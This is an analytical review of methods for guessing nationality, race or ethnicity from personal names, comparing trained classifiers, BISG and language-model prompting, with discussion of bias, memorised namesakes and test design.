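A transformer, the design behind today's language models, compares every piece of its input with every other piece. Developers usually pre-train it on large amounts of ordinary text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a particular task. Inoshita fine-tuned two transformers, XLM-RoBERTa and CANINE, on the benchmark cut down from NaNa. XLM-RoBERTa, pre-trained on text in more than 100 languages, splits words into common fragments, while CANINE processes single characters. Inoshita trained the other four classifiers only on the benchmark's names: an SVM using n-grams of one to four characters; a bidirectional LSTM; a convolutional network (CNN),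 which scans for short patterns; and fastText, which averages embeddings of n-grams.

| Classifier | Correct | Correct in first five guesses | Correct region, of 14 | Correct in the third of labels with the fewest names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram SVM | 48.1% | 71.0% | 68.2% | 46.9% |
| CANINE | 45.0% | 73.3% | 68.3% | 37.9% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 44.6% | 73.2% | 69.0% | 37.2% |
| CNN | 42.5% | 69.8% | 63.7% | 38.3% |
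| LSTM | 40.2% | 68.8% | 64.7% | 35.9% |
| fastText | 25.3% | 50.5% | 45.9% | 20.1% |

The SVM scored highest, although it is the simplest of the six and was trained only on these names. Its lead over CANINE is modest but larger than the variation between repeated runs. All six scored far below GPT-4.1-mini, which got 75.9% right without any training on the benchmark.

This is unusual for text classification. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (2022) compared methods on five datasets of ordinary text and found transformers generally the best. Inoshita suggests that XLM-RoBERTa loses useful letter patterns because it splits names into fragments. That can't be the main reason, because CANINE doesn't do this and did no better.

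A likelier explanation is that pre-training teaches a model how words depend on their context, and a name on its own has almost no context. The pre-trained models seem to have learned something useful about languages, since they match or slightly beat the SVM at identifying regions and at including the right answer in their first five guesses. They are worse at choosing among neighbouring countries, which depends on details of spelling that they had to learn from about 600 training names per label.

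Most of the SVM's lead comes from labels outside the most common third. Within that third, XLM-RoBERTa was slightly ahead, at 48.1% against 47.0%. Inoshita attributes XLM-RoBERTa's weakness on the other labels to pre-training text that is mostly in English and other European languages. The doubts about how Inoshita ranked the labels apply here too, though both classifiers were evaluated with the same ranking.

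The training settings could also be part of the reason. Inoshita gives one learning rate for each transformer, and a wider search might have closed the three-point gap. *Linear Classifier* (2023) warns that many people run pre-trained models with a fixed number of training passes, and recommends always testing a linear classifier alongside them.

### NameBERT

If the transformers lacked examples, more data should help. For NameBERT, Ming and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT, an older Google transformer, on about a million academic names, nearly 18 times as many as Inoshita used. BERT splits each name into fragments and produces a vector for the whole name, and a final linear layer turns this vector into scores for 99 countries. To compare NameBERT with classifiers that use fewer groups, the researchers merged its countries into EthnicSeer's 12 or NamePrism's 39. These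 are the results for the version trained only on real names:

| Test names | Groups | Earlier classifier | Its accuracy | Its macro-F1 | NameBERT's accuracy | NameBERT's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 12 | EthnicSeer | 67.7% | 0.55 | 80.8% | 0.74 |
| Academic | 39 | NamePrism | 58.9% | 0.38 | 78.7% | 0.60 |
| Academic | 99 | name2nat | 46.7% | 0.14 | 69.9% | 0.35 |
| Wikipedia | 12 | EthnicSeer | 74.8% | 0.62 | 80.7% | 0.73 |
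| Wikipedia | 39 | NamePrism | 60.9% | 0.11 | 78.3% | 0.50 |
| Wikipedia | 99 | none comparable | – | – | 55.2% | 0.34 |

NameBERT has an advantage on the academic rows because it was trained on the same source and the same kind of label. The comparison with EthnicSeer on Wikipedia names is more convincing, because EthnicSeer was trained on Wikipedia and NameBERT wasn't. On the 99 countries, NameBERT's accuracy is 15 points lower on Wikipedia names than on academic names. Its 55.2% is close to the 55.1% that Park reported for name2nat, though Park's test had 173 labels. Ming and colleagues got 95.8% when they ran name2nat on the Wikipedia names, but the package looks up names it has stored, so that figure doesn't measure prediction.

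The low macro-F1 scores show that NameBERT still does badly on many of the 99 countries. Ming and colleagues don't report results for an n-gram classifier trained on their academic names, so their results show that NameBERT beats older tools trained on other data, but not whether a transformer was necessary.

NameBERT is much faster and cheaper to run than a large language model. On a laptop's graphics processor it classified 1,831 names a second, so a million names would take about nine minutes. The researchers also sent names to three commercial models from 2025 over the internet:

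| Model | Names per second | Time for a million names | Cost of a million names |
|---|---|---|---|
| NameBERT | 1,831 | 9 minutes | close to $0 |
| Gemini 3 | 4.8 | 58 hours | $824 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.3 | 65 hours | $282 |
| GPT-5 | 3.7 | 75 hours | $469 |

Sending many requests at once, as Inoshita did with up to 50, shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost. The NameBERT figure leaves out the laptop and its electricity. Ming and colleagues tested language models on a separate, balanced sample of names but gave no NameBERT score for it, so their results don't show how much accuracy users give up for NameBERT's speed.

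### Training on names written by GPT-5

Ming and colleagues trained a second version of NameBERT with the help of GPT-5's names for 57 countries, all of which had fewer than 6,000 real ones. About 3,000 names per country went into the training data and about 1,000 into a test. Accuracy on names from these rare countries changed as follows:

| Test names | Trained on real names only | Trained with GPT-5's names added |
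|---|---|---|
| Real academic names that GPT-4o had accepted | 48.2% | 50.5% |
| The same names plus GPT-5's | 28.2% | 77.3% |
| Real Wikipedia names | 41.4% | 42.9% |

The large gain comes almost entirely from the names that GPT-5 wrote. The published accuracies imply that these made up about 78% of the rare-country names in the mixed test, and that accuracy on them rose from about 22% to about 85%. The gain on real names was only one or two points, while across all countries, accuracy on Wikipedia names fell from 55.2% to 54.4% and macro-F1 from 0.34 to 0.30.

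One explanation is that GPT-5 wrote national prototypes, the names that first come to mind for a country, instead of a realistic sample of its people's names. A classifier could easily learn these prototypes but improve little on real people's names, some of which are minority, colonial or imported. But the two tests also weight countries differently. The real names come mainly from the better-covered of the 57 countries, where NameBERT already had thousands of examples and needed less help. GPT-5's names are spread more evenly and include countries with hardly any real names, such as Bhutan. Scoring real and generated names separately for each country would show how much of the difference comes from this weighting.

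GPT-5 was unlikely to produce a realistic sample because its instructions were to avoid using any first or last name more than three times. Real surnames repeat much more often. If Lee is as common in North Korea, one of the 57 countries, as it is in South Korea, about 735 of every 5,000 people there have it. Even if the limit applied separately to each request, GPT-5's list would contain far fewer Lees unless each request was for very few names. The generated names therefore probably repeat too rarely, even if they are too typical in other respects.

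Work on fiction suggests that both problems can occur. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 language models in four languages. With ordinary instructions, two randomly chosen characters had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average, as if the models were choosing at random from about 14 equally common names. Banning the overused names made the models repeat other names instead, and more than halved the share of names that appear in civil registries. This is only indirect evidence about requests for realistic names, since stories can include invented ones, but it suggests that a rule against repetition could have led GPT-5 to make up names that nobody in the country has.

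*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) creates artificial names differently, by shuffling the first names and surnames of real American voters within each racial category. Each first name and surname is still real and about as common as before. However, the method needs many real names. Fifty Bhutanese names could produce up to 2,500 combinations, but no new surnames.

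Comparing GPT-5's names with a census or electoral roll from a few of the 57 countries would test the prototype explanation directly. Ming and colleagues similarly checked their real American names against baby-name records, but they don't report doing this for the names GPT-5 wrote.

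## Asking a language model for a nationality

A general-purpose language model can guess a nationality from a name without any training on labelled names. The user puts an instruction, a list of permitted countries and a name into the prompt, and the model continues the text with a country. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks one. The probabilities depend on what the model learned from its training text about spelling, languages, migration and well-known people, and the user can't tell from the answer alone which of these mattered.

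The answer also depends on how common each nationality is assumed to be, which the prompt usually doesn't specify. Inoshita reports that GPT-4.1-mini classified a person named Jordan Williams as American, while the label was Welsh. Worldwide, American is the better guess, because the United States has about a hundred times as many people as Wales. But Inoshita's benchmark has as many Welsh names as American ones. A classifier trained on the benchmark learns these proportions from the data, whereas a language model would need to be given them in the prompt.

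### Six ways to ask

Inoshita gave GPT-4.1-mini the benchmark's 7,534 test names and asked for the five most likely of the 99 nationalities, in order. The model chose its answers partly at random, so Inoshita ran each test three times and averaged the results. Six prompting methods were compared:

- Zero-shot prompting gives only the instruction and the list.
- Few-shot prompting adds 14 solved examples, one from each region.
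- Chain of thought asks the model to analyse the name's features in writing before it answers.
- Self-consistency puts the same question five times and takes the most frequent answer.
- Least-to-most prompting narrows the answer from continent to region to nationality.
- Self-reflection asks the model to criticise its first answer and revise it if necessary.

Inoshita also had the model name the region or the continent instead of the nationality:

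| Method | Nationality (of 99) | Nationality in first five guesses | Region (of 14) | Continent (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 77.6% | 89.3% | 75.1% | 84.7% |
| Self-consistency | 76.3% | 88.0% | 71.0% | 82.4% |
| Zero-shot | 75.9% | 87.7% | 71.5% | 82.6% |
| Few-shot | 73.0% | 86.8% | 69.7% | 85.4% |
| Chain of thought | 70.9% | 85.3% | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Least-to-most | 61.9% | 76.7% | 66.1% | 83.2% |

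Even the worst prompting method beat the best trained classifier, which scored 48.1%. The elaborate methods gained little over the plain instruction. Self-consistency gained 0.4 points, which is no larger than the variation between runs, and it needs five times as many answers. Self-reflection gained 1.7 points, or about 130 names.

Chain of thought lowered the score by five points, although it often helps with arithmetic and logic. Inoshita suggests that writing out the reasoning can commit the model to a wrong hypothesis. Each token depends on the text before it, so once the model has written that a suffix is typically Russian, "Russian" becomes a more likely answer even if the rest of the name looks Ukrainian. A direct answer can use all the model's associations with the full name at once, including those it would not put into words. In a second study, Inoshita argues that models recall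 examples more reliably than they apply rules about suffixes, and reports 81.7% for a method that has the same model list namesakes first. The output limit may also have contributed, because the analysis and the five guesses together had to fit in 256 tokens, somewhat under 200 English words.

Stepwise narrowing did the most damage because the model can't recover from an early mistake. If it puts a Kenyan name in Asia, Kenya is no longer among the options. The table makes it possible to estimate where the errors arose, assuming that the three tests followed the same steps. The model chose the right continent for 83.2% of names. Given the right continent, it chose the right region 79% of the time (66.1 / 83.2), and given the right region, it chose the right nationality 94% of the time (61.9 / 66.1):

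0.832 × 0.79 × 0.94 ≈ 0.62

So the last step, which requires the finest distinctions, was the most accurate. The model had more trouble with continents and regions.

### Better at countries than at regions

The zero-shot results have the same oddity. The model scored 71.5% when choosing among 14 regions and 75.9% when choosing among 99 nationalities, though choosing among regions should be easier. When Inoshita converted the model's nationality answers into regions, 86.2% were correct, so the model could have scored at least 14.7 points higher on regions. Inoshita attributes the result to a ceiling effect, meaning that the model was already so accurate on nationalities that it had little room to improve, but this can't explain why it scored lower on regions.

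The most likely explanation is that the model and the benchmark define the regions differently. Inoshita's scheme counts only Norwegian as "Northern Europe", while the United Nations' statistical scheme also puts Britain, Ireland and the Baltic states there. If the model placed every English, Welsh, British and Irish name in Northern Europe, that alone would lower its score by 4.2 points. Africa may also be a source of errors, because the benchmark has 16 African labels but only 15 in its Africa region, so one, probably Egyptian, must count as Middle Eastern. Unless the prompt listed the members of each region, the model had to guess the boundaries.

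Two other results fit this explanation. The correct region was among the model's first two guesses for 87.2% of names, close to the 86.2% from converted answers, as one would expect if many errors came from choosing a neighbouring region. XLM-RoBERTa, which learned the scheme from labelled examples, shows no such gap. It scored 69.0% when trained to predict regions and 66.8% when Inoshita converted its nationality answers.

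Few-shot examples raised the score for continents by almost three points but lowered it for regions by almost two. One example per region may be too few to show where a boundary lies. The model may also have learned nationalities better than regions, since text about a person is more likely to call them Norwegian than Northern European. Listing each region's countries in the prompt would separate the two explanations. For now, asking for the country and looking up its region is the better method, and it also makes the regional scheme explicit.

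The 86.2% includes all the names whose nationality was right, but Inoshita misreads it as the share of wrong nationality answers that fell in the right region. GPT-4.1-mini made far fewer errors than XLM-RoBERTa, but its errors were only slightly more likely to fall in the right region (788 of 1,831, or 43%, compared with 41%).

### Academics and made-up people

Other tests give quite different scores, even for similar models. Ming and colleagues gave three models about 4,000 academics' names, with up to 50 from each of 99 countries. *An analysis of ChatGPT's performance in predicting countries and regions of origin* (Seboe, 2026) used 2,515 names from 63 countries, made by randomly combining popular first names and surnames.

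| Model | Names | Countries | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (Inoshita) | People with Wikipedia pages | 99 | 75.9% |
| ChatGPT-4o (Seboe) | Random combinations of popular names | 63 | 70% |
| GPT-5 (Ming and colleagues) | Academics | 99 | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o (Ming and colleagues) | Academics | 99 | 54.4% |
| Claude 3.5 (Ming and colleagues) | Academics | 99 | 46.5% |

GPT-4o's score differs by more than 15 points between two tests, so a single accuracy figure for a model means little without a description of the names tested. The academics' names are harder, partly because some include only an initial and each academic is labelled with their employer's country. Seboe's popular names are probably more typical of their countries than most real people's names, and the test has fewer countries to confuse. The names from Wikipedia may also be easier because the model may have read about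 the people.

GPT-5 got 41.4% of the names wrong at the level of countries. When Ming and colleagues merged the 99 countries into NamePrism's 39 groups, the error rate fell to 24.7%, and with EthnicSeer's 12 groups it fell to 20.9%. This partly supports their conclusion that the low score for countries mainly reflects confusion between closely related countries rather than poor labels, but about half the errors remained even with 12 broad groups. Some of those may be due to misleading labels, since merging countries doesn't correct the label of an Indian who works in Germany.

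Seboe's regional score was much higher, at 95.8%. ChatGPT did well on countries with a distinctive language, such as Japan, and worse on those that share English, French or Spanish. When Seboe repeated the test five days later, in November 2024, accuracy was almost the same (70.3%, up from 69.7%), but some answers changed. Agreement on countries between the two rounds was 0.84 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Chance agreement is low with 63 countries, so about 15% of the names must have received a different country the second time.

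### The standard American method

Researchers in the United States more often want to know race than nationality. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of where they live. Regulators have used it to enforce fair-lending law, and political scientists use it to measure racial differences in turnout. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of Los Angeles, used it because California doesn't record race when people register to vote.

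BISG is an application of Bayes' rule in which the place supplies the prior:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | place)

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 White people and 3 in 1,000 Black people have a certain surname. In a neighbourhood that is 80% White and 20% Black, 0.08% of residents are White and have the surname, and 0.06% are Black and have it, so a resident with the surname has a 57% chance of being White. In a neighbourhood that is 30% White and 70% Black, the chance is 12.5%.

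The formula assumes that surname and place are independent within each race, which is only roughly true. Korean and Vietnamese Americans, for example, both count as Asian but often live in different places. BISG also needs detailed data. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) explains that the Census Bureau publishes racial breakdowns only for surnames with at least 100 bearers, and only for a few broad groups. For anyone with a rarer surname, BISG can use only the place. Most countries publish no such tables.

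### Language models against BISG

In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) tested whether a language model could do the same job without the tables. Florida and North Carolina record the race that voters give when they register. Dasanaike drew 10,000 voters from each state, split equally among White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, and gave six models each voter's full name and county. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model released in late 2025, performed best.

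The paper's summary reports accuracy of up to 84.7% for language models against 68.2% for BISG, but these figures come from different samples. The 84.7% comes from a sample of 300 Florida voters, on which BISG scored 79.8%. On the full Florida sample, Gemini scored 83.8% and BISG 68.2%.

Much of that gap arises because Gemini was given first names and BISG wasn't. With only surname and county, Gemini's accuracy in Florida fell to 76.0%. Dasanaike's follow-up in October 2026, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, adds a version of BISG that uses first and middle names. That version scored 78.0% in Florida, about six points below Gemini. The county made little difference to Gemini's accuracy, which was 82.8% without it.

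The lead also depends on the equal group sizes. These are the shares of each group that the two methods classified correctly:

| Group | Florida: Gemini | Florida: BISG with full names | North Carolina: Gemini | North Carolina: BISG with full names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.4% | 91.5% | 84.4% | 92.9% |
| Black | 81.7% | 67.0% | 80.0% | 65.2% |
| Hispanic | 92.3% | 93.1% | 84.9% | 81.2% |
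| Asian | 72.8% | 60.4% | 84.5% | 74.4% |

Gemini correctly identified many more of the Black and Asian voters than BISG did, but fewer of the White voters. About 60% of voters in both states are White. If the other three groups made up equal shares of the remaining 40%, Gemini would be more accurate overall in Florida (86% to 84%) and BISG in North Carolina (85% to 84%). Gemini's clearest advantage is with rare surnames. It correctly classified 86.5% of voters whose surnames were missing from the census table, compared with 42.9% for BISG without first names.

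A language model can also take other information into account without a new formula. Dasanaike tried this on the 300 Florida voters. Adding party registration raised accuracy from 84.7% to 86.7%, adding age raised it by 0.3 points, using a ZIP code in place of the county made no difference, and adding gender lowered it by 0.7 points. Using everything together gave no improvement. Two points on 300 voters is six people, so even the effect of party may be chance. Inferring race from party would also make any study of how party differs by race circular.

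### Richer neighbourhoods and biased gaps

Wealthy areas tend to be mostly White, so BISG's prior makes it more likely to classify their Black residents as White, as in the example of the two neighbourhoods. In North Carolina, Dasanaike found that BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and over 65% in the richest. Its error rate rose by 3.7 percentage points for every additional $10,000 of median income. Gemini's error rate showed no statistically significant rise with income.

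The October follow-up had more mixed results in four states. Among Black voters, using Gemini about halved the relationship between income and being misclassified as White in North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina, but not in Florida. It didn't weaken that relationship among Hispanic voters. Hispanic voters with names that look White tend to live in richer areas, so even a method that relied on names alone would misclassify those in richer areas as White more often.

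Such errors matter when researchers use inferred races to measure inequality. Chasalow and colleagues show that giving everyone their single most likely race shrinks the measured gap between two groups, provided the outcome doesn't depend on the name once race and place are known. For two groups in one place, the gap shrinks by a proportion equal to the sum of the two error rates. If 20% of the people classified as White are Black and 10% of those classified as Black are White, a real gap of 10 points is measured as 7 points.

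Real data show the same shrinkage. In North Carolina, the share of registered Democrats is 58 points higher among Black voters than among White voters. The estimated gap was 41 points using Gemini's classifications and 17 using uncorrected BISG. A statistical correction designed for BISG raised its estimate to 61, closer to the true gap than Gemini's. For turnout and neighbourhood income, however, Gemini's classifications gave more accurate gaps than even corrected BISG.

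The correction needs reliable probabilities, which language models rarely supply. Gemini returns no probabilities, and GPT-4o's were overconfident. Chasalow and colleagues therefore had Gemini write lists of surnames typical of each racial group instead, and then clustered voters' surnames by how closely they resembled each list. They compared where each cluster is common with where each racial group lives to work out how common the cluster is within each group. This gives the first term of the BISG formula without a census table of surnames.

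The place data also correct for misleading names on the lists. Gemini's list of Asian surnames included Lee, although most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. The resulting probabilities were about as accurate as standard BISG's, and in Florida a few hundred surnames per group were enough to reach that accuracy.

### Newer models and more reasoning

The October follow-up compared 35 models on 2,000 voters from each of four states, again with equal numbers from the four racial groups. Each model ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so that it wrote out little or no reasoning before answering. These are some of the results:

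| Method | Florida | North Carolina | Alabama | South Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISG, surname only | 67.4% | 69.5% | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| BISG with full names | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.2% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 77.5% | 72.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.4% | 78.1% | 74.9% | 72.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 79.7% | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.2% | 80.3% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

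Thirty of the 35 models beat surname-only BISG in every state, but only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the full-name version in all four. Progress has been slower than on most other tasks. GPT-4o, from 2024, is within four points of the best model in every state and ahead of GPT-6 Luna. This is probably because names and counties don't contain enough information to do much better; for example, no model can reliably tell a Black voter called James Williams from a White one.

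More reasoning raised accuracy by about two points for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, but lowered it by 12 to 40 points for four other OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 mini dropped the most, from 73% to 33%, because it classified 91% of the voters as White. Perhaps these models' reasoning gave more weight to the White majority in the US than to the name. But even the true share of White voters, about 60% in Florida and North Carolina, would not justify classifying someone with a typical Hispanic or Asian name as White. In Inoshita's test, reasoning lowered accuracy by only five points, so that result can't predict how a newer model will respond.

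The finding about examples has held up better. Adding five solved examples to the prompt lowered accuracy for all five models that Dasanaike tested this way, including Gemini 3.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V4. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 75% to 48%, mostly because it gave answers outside the permitted categories. When the prompt contained only the name and location, GPT-4o gave an invalid answer or declined for 1,842 of 2,000 voters. A very low score can therefore reflect the wording of the prompt rather than the model's ability to classify names.

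### Other countries and other scripts

Outside the United States, accuracy varies with how clearly names mark the groups. Lebanon's voter register records religious sect, and Gemini 3.0 Flash identified the correct sect, out of seven, for 66.5% of voters. It was right for 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are distinctive, but only 34% of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians. In India, the model classified people into four caste categories with 75% accuracy in Bihar, where many surnames indicate caste, and 58% in Rajasthan, where fewer do.

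Models also tend to assign ambiguous names to the largest group. Gemini classified 24.7% of a sample of Ugandan voters as Baganda, the country's largest ethnic group, compared with 16.5% in the census. In Costa Rica, it identified almost none of the Indigenous population, who mostly have Spanish names.

The Lebanese names were in Arabic script, so Gemini can evidently work without Latin letters. But Dasanaike didn't test the same names in both scripts, so it's unclear whether the original script makes the task easier. Inoshita's benchmark has only romanised names.

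*Characterizing Bias* (2025) had models choose between people with names typical of mainland China, which uses Simplified characters, and people with names typical of Taiwan, which uses Traditional ones. Most models favoured the Taiwanese names, but when the two options were the same name in different scripts, most favoured the Simplified version. This suggests that models respond to the script as well as the name, although the study tested preferences rather than guesses about origin. In a nationality test, Traditional characters could point to Taiwan even when the romanised name would fit either place.

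## Working out the origin or remembering the person

A language model can correctly work out a person's nationality from their name, using what it has learned about spelling and about where given names and surnames are common. It can also recognise the name of someone described in its training data and give that person's nationality. Inoshita credits GPT-4.1-mini's large lead over the trained classifiers to "world knowledge", which covers both. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use a model on customers, patients or voters, because hardly any of them will have a biography in the training data.

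### Voting with famous namesakes

Inoshita's second study, from January 2026, sets out to use the model's memory. The method is called LAMA (LLM Associative Memory Agents) and relies on namesake recall. Instead of asking GPT-4.1-mini for a nationality, it asks for famous people with the same or a very similar name and counts their nationalities:

1. Two requests go to the model at the same time. One asks for famous people in general and the other for athletes and entertainers. Each can return up to four people with their nationalities, and both tell the model to include only people it is confident exist.
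2. The most frequent nationality becomes the first guess. In a tie, the one recalled first wins. Someone who appears on both lists counts twice.
3. If both lists are empty, which happened for 17 to 18% of the names, the model guesses the nationality directly.
4. A final request fills the second to fifth places.

In symbols, the number of votes for a nationality y is

C(y) = Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y]

where yᵢ is the nationality of the i-th person recalled, and the bracket counts 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The first guess is the y with the largest C(y).

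In an invented run for the name Rita Silva, the first list contains Aníbal Cavaco Silva, a former president of Portugal, and two Brazilian politicians, Marina Silva and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The second contains three Portuguese athletes (Bernardo Silva, André Silva and Rui Silva) and the Brazilian footballer Thiago Silva. Portuguese wins by four votes to three, although Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal and Silva is extremely common there. The vote depends on who is famous, not on how many people have the name.

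LAMA got 81.7% of the benchmark's names right, four points more than the best of the direct prompting methods. Inoshita then removed parts of it to see which ones mattered. The full method scored 81.4% in this comparison:

| Version | First guess correct | Correct in first five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.4% | 90.0% |
| Without the general list | 81.2% | 89.7% |
| Without the list of athletes and entertainers | 81.2% | 89.7% |
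| Without the request for second to fifth places | 81.5% | 85.7% |
| Without any recall | 75.0% | 88.2% |

Recalling people improves accuracy by 6.4 points, or about 480 of the 7,534 test names. Voting alone can't explain this gain, since a vote among five direct guesses added only 0.4 points, so naming people itself evidently helps the model.

Removing either list lowers the score by only 0.2 points, or about 15 names, which is less than the variation between runs. Removing both lowers it by far more than the two separate losses added together. These figures suggest that the lists are mostly redundant and that one would be enough, since removing one would lower the score more if each supplied people that the other missed. Inoshita, who also notes the larger loss from removing both, concludes instead that the lists complement each other.

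### Who the namesake is

Inoshita compares the method to the way someone who meets a stranger called Tanaka might remember Kakuei Tanaka, a Japanese prime minister, and infer that the stranger is Japanese. However, the names in this benchmark are titles of Wikipedia biographies, so a "namesake" in the model's output may be the person whose nationality it is meant to infer.

Inoshita lists eight names that recall got right and self-reflection, the best direct method, got wrong. One is Santokh Singh Matharu, labelled Kenyan, which self-reflection classified as Indian. Most famous people called Singh are Indian, so they should have led the model to answer Indian, but Matharu himself played field hockey for Kenya at the Olympics. Another is Natalie Cook, labelled Australian, which self-reflection classified as American. Nothing in her name distinguishes an Australian from an American, a Canadian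 or an Englishwoman, but an Australian called Natalie Cook won an Olympic gold medal in beach volleyball in 2000. The model could have listed other people in both cases, since the published table gives only the final answers, but a much simpler explanation is that it remembered these two.

For a stranger with either name, the answer counted as wrong would have been the better guess, because India has vastly more Sikhs than Kenya and the United States has about twelve times as many people as Australia. A method that gives every Natalie Cook the nationality of the most famous one does well on a test made up of famous people but worse on a customer list.

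Some of the method's errors show the same bias towards famous people. It labelled Guillermo Cerda, a Mexican, as Chilean and Riad Hammadou, an Algerian, as French, while self-reflection got both right. Inoshita attributes such errors to better-known namesakes from other countries. If that is correct, the model does sometimes use information about other people, at least when it has none about the test person. Olo Brown may be a different kind of error. His label is Samoan, and recall gave Australian. He was born in Samoa but played rugby for New Zealand, which isn't among the 99 permitted answers, so even a model that had accurate information about him might have been marked wrong.

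The overall results don't show how often the model recognised the test person. With recall, the model mistook 16 of the 80 Australians for Americans, down from 27. Since the two countries share most of their names, that improvement probably came from knowing the people. But asking only for athletes and entertainers worked as well as using both lists. If the gain came entirely from recognising test people, this restriction should have hurt the results for politicians and scientists, unless the model ignored it and named them anyway. The model also returned empty lists for 17 to 18% of the names, which limits how often it could have named the test person.

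Some of the recalled people may also not exist. Inoshita's program accepts any entry with a name and a permitted nationality, and doesn't check it against an outside source. A model that invents a Russian footballer because a name looks Russian is still inferring the origin from the name, even though the output looks like a memory.

### A program with a removable memory

Park's package name2nat shows how much difference storing names can make. It contains the names from Wikipedia and a neural network that guesses nationality from spelling. If a name is stored, as Angela Merkel and Joko Widodo are, the package returns the recorded nationality with a probability of exactly 1. It uses the network only for other names.

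Here is Park's result for the network alone, followed by those that Ming and colleagues got with the whole package:

| Names | Correct |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia names, network only (Park) | 55.1% |
| Wikipedia names, whole package | 95.8% |
| Academics' names | 46.7% |
| Academics' names that GPT-4o accepted, more evenly spread over countries | 32.5% |
| Names written by GPT-5, 100 per country | 23.8% |

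The lookup therefore adds about 40 points on Wikipedia names. It can also cause errors elsewhere, because the package gives an academic who shares a name with someone on Wikipedia that person's nationality with complete certainty. Losing the lookup explains only part of the fall to 23.8%, since the package also lacks labels for countries such as Spain and Poland.

A researcher can test name2nat's network and its lookup list separately. GPT-4.1-mini has no such list to remove, because the same network holds what it learned about spelling and about Natalie Cook. From outside the model, researchers can separate the two only by changing the names.

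### What academics' names can show

Most academics have no Wikipedia page, so their names make a useful comparison. GPT-5 scored 17 points lower on academics' names than GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, scored on the Wikipedia names when asked directly. We would expect this if remembering people raises scores on Wikipedia names.

But the gap doesn't measure memory, because the academics' initials and employer-based labels could also explain it. The academics' papers and staff pages are also probably in a language model's training text, so their names aren't new to it either.

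Models can clearly work out an origin without knowing the person. They did well on Seboe's randomly combined names and on Dasanaike's American voters, most of whom are private individuals. It remains unknown how much of GPT-4.1-mini's score on direct guesses, and of the 6.4 points that recall added, depends on recognising people.

### A test that would settle it

The simplest check would be to repeat Inoshita's experiment with the same names, delete every recalled person whose full name matches the test name, and count the remaining votes. If accuracy stayed near 81%, the gain would come from other namesakes, as Inoshita believes. If it fell to about 75%, the gain would come from recognizing the person named.

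That check wouldn't cover direct guesses, because a model can recognise someone without being asked to list anybody. To test those, researchers could shuffle the surnames among test people with the same label and gender, so that Natalie Cook would swap surnames with another Australian woman. They would then remove any new combination that appears in Wikipedia. Each part of the name would still come from the right country, but the full name would belong to nobody in the model's training data. The researchers would have to shuffle within communities, since a Sikh given name with a Kikuyu surname would almost never occur in Kenya.

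Running both methods on both sets of names would give four scores. Here are some made-up ones:

| Names | Direct guess | Recall | Gain from recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 81% | 6 points |
| Recombined | 65% | 66% | 1 point |

With these figures, recognising people would account for ten points of the direct score and five of the six points that recall adds. If the recombined names scored the same as the originals, recognition would account for none of these points. With 7,534 names, each score has a margin of error of about one point, so the test could easily detect a difference this large.

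Recombined names may be more or less typical of a country than the names of its actual residents. A test on private individuals would be closer to real use. Researchers could take people whose citizenship appears in a public record and match them to the benchmark's names by country and by how common each part of the name is. But that would mean sending thousands of private people's names to a company's servers, which is a good reason to try recombined names first.

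### How rare names enter the model

Researchers can also study what a model does with a name by looking inside the model. A name first goes through the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A common name is often a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. For example, one tokenizer keeps "Emily" whole but splits "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". The model starts with one learned vector for Emily, but for Emilee it has to combine the vectors of two tokens that also occur in other words.

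*Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021) studied 3,757 American first names in four older models: BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. The more often a name occurred in the training text, the more likely it was to be a single token, with rank correlations from 0.63 in T5 to 0.84 in BERT. In BERT, 62% of the names typical of White men were single tokens, compared with 8% of the names typical of Black women.

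Wolfe and Caliskan also put every name into the same 1,000 sentences and found that the internal representations of rare names changed less from one sentence to the next. Their conclusion that the models had overfitted rare names relied on a second measurement, in which Wolfe (2022) reported a bug in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*. It measured how far each name's representation moves from its starting point, and after the correction its relationship with frequency was no longer statistically significant. Overfitting here means that a rare name stays tied to the few contexts in which the model saw it, which would be close to a memory of one person.

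The first finding stands, but some of the stability of rare names could come from the way they are split into tokens. When a name has three tokens, the second and third always follow the same letters, so part of their context never changes. *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (2023) instead compared different names with each other. In the last layer of a fine-tuned GPT-2, the rarest names resembled each other less than the most common names did.

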